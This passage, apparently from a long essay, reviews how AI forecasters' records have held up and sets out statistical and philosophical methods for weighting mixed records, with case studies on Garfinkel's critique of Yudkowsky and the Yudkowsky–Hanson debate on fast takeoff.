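| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
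| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Averaged over the seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained the result. The target was 80%, so the participants were slightly overconfident. The misses were concentrated on revenue, where more than two in five ranges failed to contain the result.

Epoch AI concluded that the group was mostly right about test scores. The FrontierMath forecast looks nearly perfect, but partly by chance. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and around 10% too high among those who answered after it. The combined median fell between the two and almost matched the result. The OSWorld forecast also looks worse than it did at first, because Epoch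 AI raised the final score from 66.3% to 72.6% after writing its analysis.

The revenue forecast was the largest miss. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple. Revenue grew 4.8 times, so even a forecast of tripling from the correct starting point, to about $19 billion, would have been too low.

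Participants also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting independently, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so these medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to prove much. The weapons forecast missed because many participants argued that models wouldn't invent new threats, and overlooked that a model could also reach the higher rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

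### Which errors ran which way

From 2021 to 2025, forecasters most often underestimated how fast scores on mathematics and knowledge tests would rise, and they also underestimated how fast companies' revenue would grow. They overestimated how fast public concern would grow and how soon AI would resist deliberate trickery. Forecasters in 2016 also overestimated progress in robots and games. Spending more on computing power doesn't by itself change public opinion or improve physical machines, which may explain part of the pattern. One exception is that the 2025 group overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test that companies were working hard to do well on.

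Skeptical and enthusiastic groups differed less than their arguments would suggest. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast test results slightly better than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference could easily be chance. The comparison also includes few real skeptics, since nine in ten participants expected such machines by 2040. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three AI Futures Project staff among the better forecasters, with Kokotajlo 41st of 413. They did well on Cybench and on public concern, where they had expected less change than the group did. Two of the three, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, did worst on RE-Bench because they expected too much progress. The list includes only staff who agreed to publish their names, so it may leave out weaker results.

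Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, reviewed her answers for the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. For 2026 she listed five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones at about 20%. If she was calibrated, AI should manage about four of the first set and one of the second.

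In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra checked the list on 13 August. Of the five tasks she had given an 80% chance, AI had already beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest Olympiad problem, and had probably made a passable visual novel. A short film seemed likely by December, and she was unsure about organising a child's birthday party. Among the 20% tasks, organising a wedding was still far off. Whether AI could write a publishable mathematics paper was arguable, because it had settled more than a dozen open questions but might not explain its work well enough for a journal. She estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Completing all five of the likelier tasks wouldn't prove that she was too cautious, because a calibrated forecaster's five 80% predictions would all come true about a third of the time if the tasks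 were independent.

The superforecasters have changed their minds more than the experts since 2022. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Their median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The superforecasters now expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, and the experts by 2030.

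Most of the 2022 tournament's questions are still open, and the next batch comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

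## How much weight to give a mixed record

People grade old predictions mainly to decide how far to believe new ones. Suppose a skeptic who has been right on 8 of 10 difficulty claims and 1 of 5 possibility claims makes another claim. The skeptic's overall hit rate is 60%, which is too low for the difficulty claims and too high for the possibility claims.

### Weighting by kind of claim

A reader can start by treating every level of reliability, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely, and then adjust for the record. Statisticians call this starting point a uniform prior. The calculation comes down to adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss:

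Expected reliability = (hits + 1) ÷ (claims + 2)

This gives 9/12, or 0.75, for difficulty claims and 2/7, or 0.29, for possibility claims. Pooling all fifteen claims gives 10/17, or 0.59. Using the pooled figure would mean trusting the skeptic's next possibility claim about twice as much as the record on such claims supports, and trusting the next difficulty claim too little.

These estimates are rough. On the same assumptions, there is a 90% chance that the skeptic's true reliability is between 53% and 92% on difficulty and between 6% and 58% on possibility. Still, there is about a 98% chance that the skeptic is more reliable about difficulty than about possibility.

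The possibility figure may be too low because it leaves out unresolved "never" claims. In this example, machines have refuted four of the five claims, and a mathematical proof supports the fifth. Someone planning only for the next ten years could instead count how many of the skeptic's "never" claims held for their first ten years. Bar-Hillel's claim about the word "pen" easily passes that test, though it turned out to be false.

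One success in five could also be bad luck. Partial pooling allows for this by moving each estimate towards the average of a wider group, and it moves the estimate furthest where there are fewest claims:

Expected reliability = (hits + k × r) ÷ (claims + k)

Here r is the group's hit rate, and k is the number of claims that the group's evidence counts as. If true reliability has a standard deviation of s across kinds of claim, then k = r(1 − r)/s² − 1. When r is 0.6, k is 5 if s is 0.2 and 23 if s is 0.1.

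| Method | Next difficulty claim | Next possibility claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate alone | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Uniform prior for each kind | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Partial pooling, k = 5 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Partial pooling, k = 23 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Uniform prior, all claims pooled | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Estimating s well would take claim-by-claim records for dozens of forecasters. It probably makes more sense to move the possibility estimate towards other skeptics' results on possibility claims than towards this skeptic's results on difficulty claims. If other skeptics were right on about 20% of possibility claims, the estimate with k at 5 would be 0.20 instead of 0.40.

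### Claims that rest on one premise

These formulas assume that each claim is a separate test. If several claims follow from one premise, they tend to come true or fail together. Correlation measures this on a scale from 0, for unrelated claims, to 1, for claims that always have the same outcome. When every pair among n claims has the same correlation ρ, the claims carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

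Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten claims with a correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as 1.8 independent claims (10/5.5). Adding more hardly helps, since even a thousand would count as slightly less than two. If the skeptic's ten difficulty claims were correlated this strongly, a record of 8 out of 10 would count as roughly 1.5 out of 1.8, and the expected reliability would drop from 0.75 to 0.64.

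Gary Marcus predicted little moat, price wars and thin profits, all on the grounds that AI companies use similar techniques and data. If all three forecasts came true, that would mostly be one success for his premise. Related mistakes can be overcounted in the same way. All five of Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 that graders unanimously marked false were about virtual reality or three-dimensional calls, so they may amount to little more than one mistake.

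A scorer can seldom measure the correlation between claims, but can ask whether the failure of one would have made the others look doubtful. If so, the claims belong in one group, and the scorer can report the number of groups next to the number of claims.

### Cooke's performance weights

Engineers and risk analysts have a formal method, called the "classical model", for weighting experts by their records. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, and two colleagues proposed it in 1988, and analysts have since used it in areas such as volcanology, public health and investment banking. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes how it works.

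The analyst asks every expert two sets of questions. Nobody knows the answers to the target questions. The calibration questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows their answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The analyst then calculates two scores from the calibration questions.

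- **Statistical accuracy** is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Someone who gives ten 90% ranges should expect one miss. Three or more misses would happen to a well-calibrated expert 7% of the time, four or more about 1%, and five or more 0.2%.
- **Information** is higher when the ranges are narrower, since a range of 5% to 10% is more useful than one of 3% to 90%.

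The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight and gives zero weight to anyone whose accuracy falls below a cut-off. Suppose Ann scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for information, Bill scores 0.1 and 3, and Carla scores 0.002 and 3. With a cut-off of 0.05, Ann gets 62.5% of the weight, Bill 37.5% and Carla none. In real studies, information scores usually differ by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, so experts can't make up for poor accuracy by sounding precise.

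The method has a good record. In 33 studies, analysts calculated the weights from some of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of those studies. But Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

It would be harder still to apply to famous AI forecasters. They would all have to give ranges for the same measurable quantities, such as the length of coding task that AI can complete at the end of 2027 or the number of cities with driverless taxis, and there would have to be enough independent questions. AI Digest's survey for 2025 came closest, with 80% ranges on seven questions, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss three or more of them about 15% of the time.

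The method also can't handle claims that something will never happen, because a claim about possibility has no range. Colson and Cooke relay a warning that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on how people behave. That would include the social effects of AI, where recent enthusiasts did worst.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Most readers have no analyst and no calibration questions. They see two people who both seem to know the subject and who contradict each other. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem. The novice has no opinions in the field, or doesn't trust them enough to use them to decide who is right. Goldman, a philosopher, lists five kinds of evidence that could still help:

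- the arguments that each expert gives, and their criticisms of each other
- agreement from other experts
- judgements of the experts' competence by people qualified to make them, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records.

Alvin Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, which only an expert can check, from exoteric ones, which a novice can also check, either immediately or later. Track records are useful because an esoteric claim can become exoteric. In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A novice couldn't judge his reasons, but anyone could check the result ten years later. A claim about which research method is sound, however, may stay esoteric for decades.

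Arguments are harder for a novice to use, because a novice often can't judge whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. Goldman suggests that if one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the novice can take this as an indirect sign, though not proof, that the first knows more. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more.

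The other kinds of evidence don't settle much in AI. Company leaders profit from optimism, and some skeptics earn a living from readers who enjoy pessimism. Credentials would have misled a novice in 1965, when Dreyfus, an outsider, did better than the experts on several claims. Armstrong and colleagues conclude from this case that a predictor's reliability is very hard to assess beforehand. Agreement from other experts counts only to the extent that they reached their views independently, just as correlated claims count for less.

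### Garfinkel on deferring to Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky has probably spent more time thinking about the risk that AI kills everyone than anyone else, and he puts the probability close to 100%. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) argued that readers should defer to Yudkowsky's estimate no more than to that of any other clever person who had studied the subject for a long time. Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, put the probability of such a catastrophe this century in the low to middle single digits of percent.

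He based this mainly on Yudkowsky's record, starting with two failed forecasts. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Garfinkel considered his other examples more disputable. They include Yudkowsky's prediction that a few programmers with little computing power would cause a sudden explosion in AI's abilities, and his treatment of arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when Garfinkel thought they had large gaps. Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

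Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller review would look better for Yudkowsky. Examples chosen because they were failures can't show how often Yudkowsky was right, but they can support the narrower claim that he has been very confident and wrong on large questions more than once. In a later comment, Garfinkel conceded that his post had not done enough to support its conclusion about deference, and said he might drop one of the examples. He still thought the record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

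Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and some readers thought it was as irrelevant as a bad school essay. Garfinkel replied that few people that age start an organisation to deal with the danger they predict, and that the old forecast closely resembles his current one. The resemblance makes the old forecast relevant, but one forecast from 1999 shouldn't count for much against someone's views more than twenty years later.

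Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to the whole method. He wrote that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry", because people with clean records mostly got them by avoiding big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought readers should correct for this and still give Yudkowsky's general outlook substantial weight. In his view, scoring each question separately misses whether a person's ideas fit together and point to useful work.

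In Ngo's example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the few key claims behind his research, and everyone else gives them 10%. A reader who halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and gives it 30% of the weight gets 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 0.2, which is twice everyone else's figure. Ngo thought that a factor of two rarely changes a decision about funding such uncertain research.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the exact probability can matter a lot. If the chance that AI kills everyone is 99.99%, preventing a deadly pandemic does long-term good in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, it does so more than half the time. Other commenters guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was around 95%, which would still make such work at most a twentieth as valuable as it would be without the risk from AI.

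Shah and Ngo were partly answering different questions. Reading an overconfident pioneer does little harm to someone looking for ideas to investigate, but a record of overconfidence should count most for someone who needs numerical estimates to divide a budget between dangers.

Another commenter pointed out that Nate Soares, who ran Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, had reached a similar estimate. The reply was that MIRI was unlikely to choose a director who disagreed. If the two men's errors had a correlation of 0.9, their opinions would count as about 1.05 independent ones. Soares may still have new arguments, which a reader can assess separately.

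### Yudkowsky and Hanson on fast takeoff

A fairer sample comes from Yudkowsky's long debate with the economist Robin Hanson about what they called "FOOM". Yudkowsky expected that at some point one AI would improve itself so fast that within weeks or hours it would be far more capable than anything else. Hanson expected AI systems and the economy around them to improve together. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (1a3orn, 2023) covers only their exchanges from 2008 to 2013, about 700 pages, and looks for predictions that later events had tested. For each prediction, 1a3orn asked whose view made the outcome more surprising.

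The last column of the table gives updated verdicts, based on evidence from the records of Marcus, the AI 2027 team and others.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict, 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts that people enter by hand, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or a computer copy of a human brain? | AI | The copy, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, weakly | Yudkowsky, more strongly |
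| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs become standard | Hanson | Hanson, though mostly through text |
| Will improvements spread from one system to others? | They will mostly stay put | Yes | Hanson | Hanson |
| Does progress depend on huge computing power? | Much less than on algorithms | Yes | Hanson | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Much less than a good design | Yes | Unclear | Disputed |
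| Will progress come from a few deep insights or many small ones? | A few, perhaps ten | Many | Depends on the reading | Disputed |
| Can one simple design master many subjects? | Yes, by his later account | No, by Yudkowsky's later account | Unclear who predicted it | Largely true; still unclear who predicted it |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better, and that other weightings gave anything from a tie to a clear Hanson win. Counting the first five questions equally gives Hanson three and Yudkowsky two. But two of Hanson's successes rest on the same premise, that AI designs would become standard. If the correlation between them is 0.5, they count as about 1.3 independent claims, and the score is roughly 2.3 to 2. Hanson's lead therefore depends mostly on how important one thinks computing power is.

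The verdict against Hanson on brain copies has become firmer. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* had already noted that machine learning had advanced much faster than brain uploading, which made his position less relevant than in 2008. Hanson also thought that AI able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AI able to use ordinary human writing. Language models reversed that order, so he should also lose a point for misjudging which was harder.

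The verdict on sharing is weaker than it looks. One commenter would have scored the claim for Yudkowsky, because companies mostly train new models without reusing old ones. Others replied that people can combine neural networks by averaging their internal numbers, though this generally works only if the networks began training from the same starting point. Knowledge now spreads between different companies' models mainly when one is trained on text generated by another. That fits Yudkowsky's remark that two AIs' thoughts would be "written in a different language", but the knowledge still spreads. The best Chinese models trail the leaders by only a few months, as one would expect from Hanson's view.

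Yudkowsky made two claims about computing power that people often merge. He estimated that a mind about as clever as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. That claim is only about what is possible, and nothing has refuted it. He also expected better algorithms to matter far more than bigger machines, which was wrong for the decade that followed. He has since suggested that researchers needed so much computing power because of their own limits. That may be true, but his forecast was about what real researchers would do.

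The evidence on how much AI depends on human knowledge has moved slightly towards Yudkowsky's view. In 2017 he cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without studying any human games. 1a3orn countered that GPT-4 had learned from a large share of everything people had written. Since then, companies have relied much more on reinforcement learning, and models have found new mathematical proofs. But models are still trained first on text that people took centuries to write.

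Yudkowsky also claimed that no AI would match people at something like biology research without being able to learn many other jobs. In 2023, 1a3orn thought there wasn't yet enough evidence to judge this. So far Yudkowsky looks right, since the model that proved the Riemann hypothesis can also write code and hold a conversation. But a narrower system reached silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, so the claim isn't true of every intellectual task.

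The main claim in dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson is still open. METR's estimate that Anthropic doubled its pace of improvement, mostly thanks to AI, is the first good evidence of the feedback both men discussed. The speed-up happened inside one company, as Yudkowsky might have expected, but it took months, used enormous computing power and left rivals fairly close behind, which fits Hanson's view better. A much sharper jump could still come.

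### Right outcome, wrong mechanism

Herbert Simon was right that a computer would become the best chess player but wrong about how it would do so. Scoring these claims separately doesn't settle how much the correct one should raise trust in his next prediction.

A right answer reached for the wrong reasons may deserve little credit because it may be luck, and luck doesn't make the person's next claim more likely to be right. But the person may also have an intuition they can't put into words, which would be a reason to give more credit. Luu allows for both possibilities in the case of someone who is right every time for bad reasons.

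Repeated successes can distinguish skill from luck. Suppose a forecaster either has skill and is right 80% of the time, or is guessing and is right half the time. A reader who starts with even odds should put the chance of skill at 62% after one success and 91% after five independent ones. If the five successes have a correlation of 0.5, they count as only about 1.7 independent successes, and the chance is about 69%. A forecaster who got one famous prediction right but its mechanism wrong therefore deserves a little credit.

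The weight a past success deserves also depends on the kind of claim that comes next. Simon's success with chess is some reason to listen when he says that machines will eventually do a task, but no reason to accept his account of how. A correct mechanism is more useful because we can apply it to new cases. Hanson expected AI designs to become standard because most technologies start out varied and then converge. 1a3orn contrasts this with Yudkowsky's views on computing power, which drew on human evolution and skull size. Hanson's idea had already succeeded with other technologies, while Yudkowsky's had only explained the past.

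However, the same economic outlook also led Hanson to Cyc and copied brains. Even with a good mechanism, a forecaster still has to judge correctly which technology it applies to.

### Old systems and new ones

Every record in AI is about systems that have since changed. Marcus's lists of easy problems that models failed were accurate for each model he tested but mostly wrong for its successors. A scorer can allow for this by counting each old claim as a fraction of a claim. If all 10 of the skeptic's claims, 8 of them correct, were about programs with hand-written rules, counting each at half weight lowers the expected reliability from 0.75 to 0.71. Counting each at a tenth lowers it to 0.60, and giving them no weight returns it to the starting value of 0.50.

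How much weight a person's record deserves depends on why they were right. Bar-Hillel blamed the failure of early translation programs on gaps that modern models have largely filled, so his correct criticism of the programs of 1960 is weak evidence about today's. Marcus's claim that language models present false statements as facts has held for several generations of models, so it is better evidence about the next one.

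A forecaster's habits probably carry over to new subjects better than knowledge of particular systems does. Someone who takes every sound observation to an extreme may well keep doing so when the subject changes, which is the best argument for including Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast. But forecasting skill can fail to transfer. The superforecasters, who had earned their reputation mostly on other subjects, underestimated AI's progress more than the experts did. The safest evidence is a person's record on the same kind of claim, about similar systems, over a similar length of time. Few people have made enough such claims, so partial pooling with less similar ones is usually unavoidable.

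### Judging the argument instead

A claimant's record is a substitute for checking the claim, so it stops mattering when anyone can check the claim directly. Nobody needs to know Anthropic's record on predictions to accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because computers have checked every step. *Epistemic deference*, a short online essay, makes the general point that "arguments screen off authority". Someone who knew the whole case for and against a position would have no reason to defer.

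Readers rarely know the whole case for a prediction, but they can often examine part of it. Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for hidden assumptions. To test a model that extends a historical pattern, they suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still hold. They apply this test to a model of Hanson's, which predicts the next great economic transformation from the timing of earlier ones such as farming and industry. Those might easily have come much earlier or later, for example if Europe had had little coal, so the pattern looks fragile. Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip, does better, since it is hard to imagine a small change that would have broken it while technological civilisation lasted. Readers can apply the test without knowing anything about Hanson's other predictions.

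A record should get less weight when it is short, when its claims rest on one premise, or when the new claim is unlike the old ones. It should get more when the argument depends on judgements that a reader can't check, because a persuasive argument from a knowledgeable person is easy to mistake for a sound one. One of Yudkowsky's defenders held that the quality of his reasoning matters at least as much as his past forecasts. Garfinkel agreed that people should consider both, and recommended a detailed reply to Yudkowsky by Paul Christiano, who accepts many of Yudkowsky's points and rejects others.

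A mixed record can count more against one part of a claim than another. Yudkowsky has published his reasons for thinking that advanced AI would be hard to control, and readers can test them one at a time. His 99% confidence that everyone will die depends on a long series of judgements about how companies, governments and future machines will behave, most of which nobody can check yet. His history of overconfidence should therefore lower a reader's trust in the 99% much more than in the reasons.
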